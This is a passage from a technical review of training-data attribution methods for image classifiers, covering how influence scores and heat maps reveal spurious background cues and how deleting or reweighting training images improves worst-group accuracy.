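To get beyond examples, Bacha and George ran an insertion test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They trained a small convolutional network on 90% of the training images and set the rest aside. They then paired each of 50 test images with the 20 set-aside images that had the highest cosine scores, giving 1,000 pairs. For each pair, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the set-aside image, replaced the others with the dataset's average colour, took one training step on the result and measured the change in the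 test image's loss. They repeated this with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

| Pixels kept | Change in loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in loss, random pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
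| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

With 20% of the pixels selected, a step on the highest-scoring pixels helped with the test image and a step on random pixels did harm, so the maps contain some information about which pixels matter. At 70% the difference was no longer statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the two selections share most of their pixels.

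It is harder to say how large the advantage of high-scoring pixels is. The whole image helped more than any selection from it, and keeping 30% of the pixels helped less than keeping 10%, which is odd if the scores rank the pixels correctly. The network may be reacting to how unusual it is for an image to be mostly flat colour. Random pixels are also a weak baseline because they are scattered, whereas high-scoring pixels probably form clumps that preserve an outline. Part of the advantage may therefore come from keeping pixels in clumps, whichever pixels they are. A map computed for a different test image would have been a stronger baseline. The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because they were calculated as if the 1,000 pairs were independent, although the pairs come from only 50 test images.

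The network had never trained on the set-aside images, so the test measures how one training step on a new image would change it. The test doesn't show how the images used in the ten epochs of training led to the network's predictions. Showing that would require retraining with parts of those images masked.

### A red patch on the sheep

In the experiment closest to the dog by the sea, Bacha and George trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square, as a planted cue, to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows.

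For one of these misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal, since the image had no square. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their Grad-CAM maps highlighted the square more than the animal. The dog on a plain surface in the four-image example is the same kind of case, because the sea in the training images counts against a test image without it.

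Another experiment varied how common the cue was. They used three CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, ships and automobiles), added a coloured patch to a share of the dog images, and trained a small network from scratch at each of 17 shares from 0% to 100%. They then added the patch to test images of ships. As the share rose, the network soon began to mistake patched ships for dogs, but it still recognized dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. At each share they took five patched ships and found the ten training images that most opposed the correct label. The fraction of the top tenth of each map that fell inside the patch also rose with the share.

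The match between behaviour and maps is encouraging, because the accuracy figures are independent evidence that the network had learned the patch. But some of the rise could come from the ranking. When more dogs carry the patch, more of the ten selected images may carry it too, and a map can't highlight a patch that isn't in the image. A patch that appeared equally often in all three classes would make a better control. It wouldn't help the network tell the classes apart, so if a map still highlighted it, the cause would be its bright colour and sharp edges.

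A patch is also easier to pick out than the sea, because it is small, always looks the same and never moves, while the sea varies from picture to picture and may fill most of the frame. Bacha and George did not measure whether the maps pick out a natural background that a network is known to rely on. Waterbirds would be an obvious dataset for this test, since the outline of every pasted bird is known.

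The network's design also affects how much detail the maps can show. A vision transformer's maps are made of blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the size of its patches. Bacha and George also computed maps from the internal layers of the ResNet-18. These stayed on the object until the last convolutional layer, where they spread over more of the picture. A map from that layer could therefore highlight the sea just because it is coarse.

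### When the ranking misses the cue

A map of a training image is useful only if the image contains the cue, so the ranking has to put such images near the top. In the sheep experiment, almost any sheep at the top of the list would have had the square. In *DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2024) set a harder task, in which only some of the training images in one class carried an added mark, such as a small box or a frame. They took marked test images from other classes that the network had misclassified as that class, and checked whether each attribution method ranked the marked training images first. For a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, nearly all the methods, including gradient cosine similarity, failed almost completely.

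Their own method scored perfectly. It replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, whose score for a class is a sum over training images:

score = Σᵢ λᵢ · fᵢᵀf_test,

where fᵢ and f_test are the features that the network computes for the two images and λᵢ is a weight learned for training image i. The perfect score needs a qualification. The method has a setting that controls how many training images get a non-zero weight, and the reported result is for the best choice. On handwritten digits, three of the settings failed at this task and a much lower one succeeded. Someone who doesn't know the cue has no way of telling which setting has worked.

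To divide a training image's contribution among pixels, Yolcu and colleagues pass each term of the sum back through the network, splitting it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays about the same. This produces two heat maps for each pair of test and training images, one on each image. Unlike the values in a gradient map, the values in each heat map add up to roughly the training image's contribution.

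One of their examples is a picture of a dalmatian. The training image that counted most strongly against the label "dalmatian" was labeled "collie" and showed a collie with a dalmatian beside it. The map marked the dalmatian as the part that counted against the label. In another example, the maps marked the ears and fur as the parts that supported the label "wolf" in every pair. The training images that most supported that label all showed wolves among grass or leaves, so without the maps they could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the classifier relied on the background.

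Yolcu and colleagues chose these examples, and in their only controlled check, they erased parts of a test image, a handwritten 2. They didn't mask the highlighted part of a training image and retrain the model, so their maps of training images have even less direct support than Bacha and George's.

### Work from 2026

Recent work on this has mostly concerned language models. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for training-data attribution, can split an influence score over the words of a training text so that the parts add up to the full score. In a linear layer, the gradient for a text is a sum of one term per position, so its dot product with the test gradient is also a sum over positions. This still holds if the test gradient is first multiplied by an approximate inverse Hessian such as EK-FAC. The same arithmetic should work for a vision transformer, which has image patches in place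 of words, but the state at a patch of sea may already contain information about the dog.

For image generators, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) scores patches of training images by their similarity to patches of the generated picture. The method doesn't use the model, so it would give the same scores for any two classifiers trained on the same photographs. This makes it unsuitable for finding out what a particular classifier learned.

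The nearest relative of Bacha and George's method is for models that take both pictures and text. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the model's internal state at each word or image patch as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for something a person could name, such as a bottle. They then compute how each feature at each patch of a training image contributes to that image's influence on a prediction:

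contribution = −r · ∂P/∂r.

Here r is how active the feature is at that patch, and P is the influence score without its minus sign, which is the product of the test gradient, the inverse curvature and the training gradient. Multiplying by r means that a feature absent from a patch contributes zero. The result is a closer estimate of the effect of removing the feature than the gradient alone, although it still assumes that the effect changes linearly with r.

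The dictionary has to be trained to keep each feature to a small part of the image. With an ordinary autoencoder on a small Qwen model, a typical feature was active on 69% of the patches of an image in a question-answering dataset, too many to tell an object from its surroundings. After Yao and colleagues added penalties that push each feature into a few connected regions, a typical feature was active on 12% of the patches.

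To test the scores, Yao and colleagues removed the 256 features with the most influence and counted how often the model's answer changed. With a small Gemma model on the same questions, 38.3% of the answers changed, compared with 8.3% when they removed the 256 most active features. So the influence scores pick out features that the trained model needs for its answers. But they removed the features while the model was answering and left the training data unchanged, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently had those patches been missing from its training images. They leave stronger checks against retraining to future work.

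Bacha and George's long-term aim is to trace predictions to concepts that people recognize, rather than to pixels. *Concept Influence* (2026) takes a step towards this for language models. It replaces the test example with a direction in the model's internal state that represents a trait, such as flattery, and ranks the training examples by their effect on that direction. An image classifier could in principle have a direction for "sea". The ranking would then show which photographs led the network to detect the sea, but only if someone had first thought to test for it.

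## Finding a background cue that nobody suspected

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the cue, often because they had planted it. Someone judging a finished classifier usually doesn't know whether to look for the sea, a watermark or the colour of the light. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution helps when the cue is unknown.

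### A tag, a stripe and a blur

They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three cues: a short text tag like the ones on hospital X-rays, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. They paired each cue with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. The blur is the cue most like the sea behind a dog, because it covers the object's surroundings.

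To check that a network had learned the cue, they defined a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the fraction that switched to that class. For example, if the tag was the cue for beagles and adding it to 200 pictures of other breeds made the network classify 180 of them as beagles, the score would be 0.90. They called a network reliant if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three cues and all classes were below 0.1. They left networks in between out of the comparison, so the study covers only clear cases.

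For heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures, again based on structural similarity:

- The known-cue measure compares a reliant network's map, for an image with the cue, with a mask that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- The unknown-cue measure compares the maps of a reliant and a normal network for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the user.
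- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of the two networks for an image with the cue. A high value is again bad. A variant compares the normal network's map with the mask of the cue.

For the dog breeds, the averages were:

| Comparison | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: reliant network's map and the tag mask | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
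| Tag: normal network's map and the tag mask | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Tag: the two networks' maps, image with the tag | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tag: the two networks' maps, image without the tag | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Blur: reliant network's map and the mask of the blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The top two rows are nearly the same. With the input gradient, the map of a network that ignored the tag resembled the tag mask slightly more than the map of a network that depended on it did. Part of the similarity may come from the measure, since a mask of a small tag is almost entirely black and so resembles any mostly dark map, but that would inflate the scores in the top row too. The methods did somewhat better on the hand X-rays, where the reliant networks scored 0.09 to 0.21 higher against the mask than the normal networks.

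The maps did badly on the blur even when the cue was known. In the 2020 experiment with animals pasted onto sky and bamboo, the same four methods scored between 0.58 and 0.70 against a mask of the background, so the size of the region probably doesn't fully explain the poor results. A blurred region may receive so little attribution because it has few sharp edges.

The numbers for images without the tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, so for three of the methods the maps of reliant and normal networks looked rather different. They still conclude that users can't detect an unknown cue from the maps. That is reasonable for a user who has no normal network for comparison. But the measurement lacks a baseline, because two normal networks trained from different starting points might also produce maps that differ this much.

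They also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. The user collects pictures that show the concept, and a linear classifier learns which direction in the network's internal features separates them from other pictures. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but not the blur. The scores for other concepts, such as the bones of the wrist, did not indicate a problem. A variant called ACE proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images tested, and segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

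### Rankings when the test image lacks the cue

Influence-function estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate each network and ranked the training images by their influence on the linear model. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so the rankings may miss some of what the networks had learned.

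When the test image contained the cue, images with the cue made up a larger share of the training images ranked most influential for a network that relied on the cue than for a normal one. When the test image lacked the cue, a statistical test did not detect a difference between the two kinds of network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the investigator has to choose a test image with the cue, which means already suspecting it.

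The statistical test was weak, however. For each test image, it used only the share of top-ranked training images that had the same label. If the top ten X-rays all carried the tag, this measure would show only that their labels matched the test image's. It can even make a faulty network look better than a sound one, because images that share a tag also share a label.

Bacha and George's red-patch experiment is only weak evidence against the conclusion. Their misclassified sheep had no patch and the most influential training images did, but almost any list of training sheep would have shown the patch. The researchers had also planted it themselves and knew which corner to look at. Someone who didn't know about the patch might well have noticed it too, but could easily have overlooked a blur in its place.

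Unlike a tag, a background is present in every picture, so a test image can help the investigator find a background cue without containing that cue. In the five-image example, a dog on grass was a good test image for finding the cat by the sea, although it shows no sea. The test image must still break the usual pairing of object and background, and someone who suspects nothing has no reason to pick such a picture unless the classifier gets it wrong.

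### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, on the same scale from 1 to 5 as in the 2020 user study. The median ratings were:

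| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Reliant model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had been told nothing, all three explanations lowered the reliant model's median rating from 4 to 3, which is the midpoint of the scale rather than a rejection. With influence rankings, the normal model also got 3, so the rankings seem to have made people warier of both classifiers without helping them identify the faulty one. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the two models' medians differed by a point. Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores gave the reliant model a median below the midpoint.

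This is stronger evidence against influence rankings than the statistical test, because the participants could look at the training images and not just count their labels. It applies to people reading the rankings without having been trained or given a procedure.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) asked whether the explanations lack the information or people fail to notice it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, they replaced people with a trained classifier. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of these networks, then tested how well it could identify which explanations from the other 60 came from a network that relied on the cue, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

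On pictures of simple drawn shapes that belonged to the cue's class but lacked the cue, the classifier was right 88–94% of the time with influential training examples and 84–90% with heat maps. With influential examples, it was also right 71–86% of the time on pictures of the other classes without the cue. This is surprising because an idealized influence method, which selected examples with or without the cue exactly as one would expect, gave accuracy no better than chance on those pictures. The classifier must have picked up side effects of the cue that a person wouldn't think to look for.

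So the explanations contain information about unsuspected cues, at least for simple shapes. Extracting it this way requires dozens of networks already known to rely on the same cue, which someone investigating an unknown cue doesn't have.

### Grouping errors by their cause in the training data

Researchers who don't suspect a particular cue can start with the pictures the classifier gets wrong. If it fails on many dogs indoors, those errors may reveal the cue. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to group errors, which treats two errors as having the same cause if the same training images influenced both.

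A direct comparison would need a list of influence scores for each test image, with one entry per training image. Wang and colleagues compress this list into an influence embedding, a vector of 100 numbers. They approximate the inverse Hessian as H⁻¹ ≈ Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M holds 100 directions in parameter space and λ the curvature along each, and define

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The dot product of a training image's embedding and a test image's embedding is the training image's estimated influence on the test image. A positive value means that the training image helps. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the test images whose embeddings are close together.

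The dogs and cats in the five-image example show why this can work. An image's loss gradient is a negative multiple of its features times its label. For a dog on grass, the features times the label are (1, −1) × 1 = (1, −1). For a cat by the sea, they are (−1, 1) × (−1) = (1, −1). The two gradients therefore point in the same direction, even though the images have different animals and backgrounds. A dog by the sea and a cat on grass also share a direction, since both give (1, 1). Clustering by direction therefore separates the images that break the usual pairing of animal and background from those that follow it.

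Deep networks are less tidy. If one considers only the last layer and leaves out the Hessian, the similarity of two images is

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) · xᵀx′,

where y is the label written as a vector with a single 1, p holds the predicted probabilities, x holds the features that enter the last layer, and the primes mark the other image. Two images end up together if the network makes similar mistakes on them and computes similar features for them. Most groups therefore contain only a few labels, and dogs indoors would probably land in a different group from cats by the sea.

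To find the source of a group's errors, Wang and colleagues sum the embeddings of the group's images and look for the training images whose dot product with that sum is most negative. They call these training images the group's opponents.

The first benchmark contains 1,235 networks with deliberately induced errors, and the score is the share of the ten top images in a discovered group that belong to the real failing group. For natural images with a planted correlation, the method scored 55%, compared with 45% for Domino, the best earlier method. For medical images, the scores were 62% against 60%. On a second benchmark, made of simple synthetic pictures, the method found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best competitor, but it also had a higher rate of false discoveries (15% against 7%).

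Wang and colleagues also searched a ResNet-18's results on ImageNet for groups of at least 25 pictures with an accuracy of 40% or less, and found 25 groups containing 954 pictures in total. One group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its strongest opponents all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake, a resemblance few people would have thought to test for.

In the experiment closest to the problem of a hidden cue, researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all the training X-rays of one age group and left the test images clean. For each cue, the worst group of errors consisted of X-rays from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the cue. But all of that age group's training images had the cue, so the 80% means only that most of the opponents came from that age group. A network that failed on that age group for another reason,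 such as a different X-ray machine, might have produced a similar list of opponents.

For two images with the same label, the factor (y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) can't be negative, so training images normally help test images of their own class. When the main opponents of the test images come from the same class, something in their features must conflict with the test images. That is a good reason to compare the two sets of images closely, though the investigator still has to spot the difference.

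People aren't reliable at this step. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people could form a wrong hypothesis about a group of pictures even when the group was coherent. A description could fit most of the pictures in a group even though the model did not underperform on all pictures of that kind. Different people also formed different hypotheses about the same group. For example, a group of misclassified dogs on carpets might lead different people to suspect carpets, small rooms or lamplight, when the real cause is that the pictures don't show the sea.

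The method also needs enough errors to form a group, and Wang and colleagues required 25. If 5% of the dogs in a test set are indoors, it takes at least 500 test pictures of dogs to get 25 misclassified indoor dogs, and more if the classifier gets some of them right. A test set with only dogs by the sea would contain no such errors.

### Auditing the data before training

Another approach is to audit the dataset for possible cues without waiting for a model to fail. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit called G-AUDIT, which gives two scores to every attribute recorded with the images, such as the year or the patient's age.

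Utility measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. It is their mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), corrected for chance. For equal numbers of dogs and cats, a background that matches the label 95% of the time has an uncorrected utility of about 0.71 bits, and one that matches it 63% of the time has about 0.05. Detectability measures how well a network can work out the attribute from the image alone. A cue with high utility is dangerous if it is also detectable, because a network can't use an attribute it can't detect in the image.

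In some tasks the disease itself changes the image, so a network could guess the attribute by first recognizing the disease. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train separate attribute predictors for each diagnosis. They applied the audit to a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the labels "malignant" and "benign":

| Recorded attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
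| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top are unrelated to the patient and probably stand for the camera or the clinic. The network could detect them even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. An investigator who checked only for age, sex and skin colour would have missed them.

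To estimate how much a utility of only 0.05 could affect a network, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully detectable mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the diagnosis, and tested the trained networks on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. At the utility of the top three attributes, the area under the curve, which is the probability that the network scores a random malignant image higher than a random benign one, fell by about 0.2. This drop is an approximate upper limit, because a real attribute is harder to detect than the mark and its link to the diagnosis would rarely reverse completely.

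*Data AUDIT* (2023), the audit's forerunner, reliably identified almost invisible planted marks, using hundreds of trained models as a check. This is an advantage over methods that need someone to notice the cue in a picture.

For backgrounds, the main limitation is that an audit covers only recorded attributes, and few photo collections have a column for "sea". A recorded attribute can still lead to the cue indirectly. If one contributor took most of the seaside pictures of dogs, the contributor's name would have a high utility, and someone looking at those pictures would notice the sea. Software that names the scene in each photograph could also supply the missing column.

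The model may also be right to use a high-risk attribute, or may ignore it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, therefore separates the attributes that correlate with a label from the smaller set that the model uses, and runs causal tests on that smaller set. Finding an attribute in the network's internal features doesn't show that the model relies on it either. In the skin-lesion data, the features of a network trained to detect malignancy predicted the patient's sex fairly well (an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect), although sex was almost unrelated to the diagnosis.

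### From a suspicion to a confirmed cue

Candidate cues can come from error clusters, audits and other methods. Kang and colleagues' token-removal test relies only on the fact that a background cue lies outside the object, so it needs a box around the object but no name for the cue. *UNBOX* (2026) works without training data or access to the network's internals. It refines a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence. The investigator then checks the pictures and the words for things that don't belong to the class.

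The investigator should define a candidate cue precisely enough that two people would agree on which pictures contain it. "Open water behind the animal" is testable, while "outdoor scenes" is too vague. The investigator should then collect new pictures of four kinds: dogs by the sea, dogs elsewhere, cats by the sea, and the sea with no animal. They should be new because the pictures that suggested the cue would tend to confirm it.

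The investigator then ranks the training images for each test picture and checks whether the sea appears near the top more often than expected by chance. Comparing test pictures with and without the sea is more informative than any single ranking. In the five-image example, the cat by the sea counts against "dog" when the test picture shows an empty sea, but in favour of "dog" when the test picture shows a dog on grass. The background can explain this reversal more easily than the cat's appearance can. A map of the training image can then help the investigator check whether the sea or another part of the picture was responsible.

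Rankings can't settle whether the classifier relies on the cue, so the last step is to change the pictures. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues can be adapted to backgrounds by pasting 200 correctly classified indoor cats onto seas and measuring the fraction that the classifier now labels "dog". Because pasting alone can change the label, the same cats are also pasted onto unrelated backgrounds such as forests. If the classifier labels 70 cats "dog" on the sea and 10 in the forest, the scores are 0.35 and 0.05, and the sea accounts for about 0.30. That is far below the 0.85 that defined a reliant network in the experiments, but it would still be a serious fault, since that threshold was meant to select clear cases and not to set a limit for safe use.

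Testing many candidate cues creates false alarms. If 20 harmless cues are tested with a 5% chance of error for each, at least one is likely to be flagged by chance, so any flagged cue should be tested again on new pictures. Requiring several methods to agree also reduces false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines 12 detectors. On synthetic data with no shortcut, three of the detectors raised false alarms, but a rule requiring seven to agree raised none. That rule is less sensitive, however, and would have missed a weak shortcut that only five detectors flagged.

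Changing the test images shows whether the classifier uses the sea, but not which training images caused it to. To find out, the investigator has to remove or alter the suspected training images and retrain the classifier.

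## Removing or reweighting training images by their influence

The simplest way to break the pairing of dogs and sea is to delete dogs by the sea until they are no more common than dogs indoors. This wastes a lot of data. Balancing the four groups of Waterbirds by deletion would leave 224 of its 4,795 images, 56 in each group. Deleting this way also treats all the images in a group alike, although some may contribute far more than others to the network's mistakes. Averaging influence scores over many pictures that the network gets wrong gives an estimate of which training images cause those errors, which helps in choosing the ones to delete.

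### Deleting the images that hurt the worst group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It requires a validation set, a smaller set of labelled pictures that the network doesn't train on. Each validation picture needs a group label such as "cat by the sea", but the training images don't. The algorithm, D3M, has four steps:

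1. Estimate the effect τ(z)ᵢ of every training image i on every validation picture z. The effect is a change in log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a positive τ means that the training image helps.
2. Average these effects within each group g to get τ(g)ᵢ.
3. Combine the groups into a group alignment score, with more weight on groups that have a high loss ℓ: Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g)·τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g), where both sums run over the groups.
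4. Delete every training image with a negative score and train a new network on the rest.

The weighting in step 3 can determine whether D3M keeps an image. Suppose the network's loss is 0.1 on dogs by the sea and on cats indoors, 0.6 on cats by the sea and 1.2 on dogs indoors. One training image of a dog by the sea has an effect of +0.4 on dogs by the sea, +0.3 on cats indoors, −0.3 on cats by the sea and −0.2 on dogs indoors. With equal weights, its score would be +0.05. With the formula's weights, dogs indoors count for 45% of the score, cats by the sea for 25% and the other two groups for 15% each, so the score is −0.06 and D3M deletes the image.

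For step 1, Jain and colleagues used TRAK with 100 networks, each trained on half of the data. They tested D3M on four datasets. Two of them, CelebA-Age and CelebA-Blond, contain photographs of celebrities. CelebA-Age labels people "young" or "old", and young women and old men are overrepresented. CelebA-Blond labels hair colour, and 94% of the blond people are women. The other two are Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" are a spurious cue for contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed together with Waterbirds, trains the network to minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

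| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| D3M, automatic version | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Balancing by deletion | Training and validation sets | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

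CelebA-Age has about 40,000 images that follow the usual pairing and 10,000 that break it, so balancing the two groups by deletion removes 30,000. D3M reached its best accuracy after removing about 10,000. Deleting every image with a negative score removes slightly more than that, but it avoids retraining the network many times to find the best number to remove.

Some of D3M's benefit could come from removing mislabelled images rather than images that taught the network the spurious cue. In CelebA-Age, the lowest-scoring kinds of image included young people with grey hair and old people with stubble, and many of these images had wrong labels. Deleting all images of the five lowest-scoring kinds raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Deleting only the mislabelled images and retraining would show how much of the gain they account for.

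The automatic version doesn't need group labels. For each class, it collects the effects τ(z) for all the validation pictures and finds the direction in which they differ most, called the top principal component. It then splits the pictures into two groups along that direction and runs D3M on them. If the network relies on different training images to recognize dogs by the sea and dogs indoors, the split should separate the two kinds of picture. But the direction could also reflect a difference unrelated to the background. For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues had to look through the components and pick the one that separated sentences with and without negation.

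The automatic version was also tested on ImageNet, where nobody had planted a cue. It separated images of strawberries on a plate from other strawberry images, and images of tench (a fish) with people from those without. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 35.6% to 50.5% for strawberries, but only from 78.1% to 80.0% for tench. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, so the gain for tench could easily be chance.

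D3M deletes thousands of images at once using effects estimated one image at a time. In the five-image example, adding up such effects badly underestimated the effect of removing all four common images. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects for this by adding a term for each pair of images, and notes that choosing the images with the highest individual scores tends to select near-duplicates.

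### Learning weights instead of deleting

In the five-image example, deleting common images doesn't help the network classify a dog on grass. That picture's score is the object's weight minus the background's weight, or 0.667. Deleting an image of a dog by the sea lowers both weights equally, so the score stays at 0.667 even after all four common images are gone. Counting the cat by the sea twice raises the score to 0.800. Standard training, by contrast, minimizes an average loss, so deleting images gives the remaining ones a larger share of that average. Reweighting can do the same without discarding any images.

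*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses influence to learn a weight for each image. Its method, GSR, first trains a network in the standard way on 90% of the training images. It then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the remaining 10% while adjusting those images' weights. GSR reweights these images because the network has already fitted the other 90%, so changing the weights of those would make little difference.

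A target set of pictures with group labels guides the adjustment. At each step, GSR fits the last layer to the weighted images and measures the loss L_g of every group in the target set. It then computes how each loss would change if image i had slightly more weight wᵢ:

∂L_g/∂wᵢ = −∇L_g(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

This is the influence function, with H now the Hessian of the weighted loss. GSR averages the result over the groups, emphasizing those whose loss has stayed high. It lowers the weight of images that increase the averaged loss, raises the weight of images that reduce it, and refits the last layer. On Waterbirds it repeats these steps 100 times, which takes less than five minutes on one graphics card.

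GSR avoids two of the problems that make influence scores unreliable in deep networks. For a single layer with a penalty on large weights, the loss is bowl-shaped, as the derivation assumes, and its Hessian is small enough to invert. GSR also takes small steps and recomputes the scores after each one, so it doesn't rely on a single calculation to predict the effect of a large change.

On Waterbirds, Qiao and colleagues report these accuracies:

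| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced validation images | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| GSR | 92.9% | 94.9% |

GSR beat Group DRO, even though Group DRO uses a group label for every training image and GSR uses group labels only for the validation set of about 1,200 images. Half of those images form the target set, and the other half are used to choose the settings and the final model. On Waterbirds, though, GSR did no better in the worst group than retraining the last layer on a balanced part of the validation set, which needs the same labels. GSR did better than that simpler method on the two text datasets and slightly worse on CelebA-Blond.

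The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful. According to Jain and colleagues, it contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Half of that is about 66, while the 10% of training images that GSR reweights should contain only five or six. The improvement would probably be smaller if counterexamples were as scarce in the validation set as in the training set.

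The two papers' results can't be compared directly because Jain and colleagues used a ResNet-18, while Qiao and colleagues used the larger ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues measured 72.5% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, 19 points below the figure in the table above, and their standard network was 17 points lower too. D3M therefore improved more over its starting point, although GSR's final score was higher (92.9% compared with 87.2%).

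Qiao and colleagues also applied reweighting to a whole network with about 5,000 parameters, trained on coloured digits. With an accurate inverse Hessian, worst-group accuracy was 94.1%, against 91.2% when they retrained only the last layer. With the LiSSA approximation it was 80.2%, slightly below standard training and well below the 91.9% they got without the Hessian. This supports Yang and colleagues' argument that a badly approximated Hessian can be worse than none. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a single step of whole-network reweighting would take 3.6 hours even with LiSSA.

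### Finding counterexamples by their influence on themselves

If no validation picture has a group label, a training image's influence on its own loss may still reveal whether it is a counterexample. This self-influence is

self-influence(z) = ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Self-influence estimates how much worse the network would do on an image if that image were missing from training. Common images score low because the network can learn the same things from similar images. In the five-image example, the cat by the sea has 27 times the self-influence of any other image.

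Real networks don't separate the images so clearly. In *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, Jung, Song and colleagues (2024) ranked the training images of four biased datasets by self-influence. For most of the datasets, fewer than a quarter of the top images were counterexamples. Self-influence is better known as a way of finding label errors, and the researchers attribute its poor performance here to the difference between label errors and counterexamples. A dog labeled "cat" contradicts what the network has learned about dogs, but a dog on a carpet still looks like a dog. A fully trained network can recognize it with what it learned from other dogs, so deleting it has little effect.

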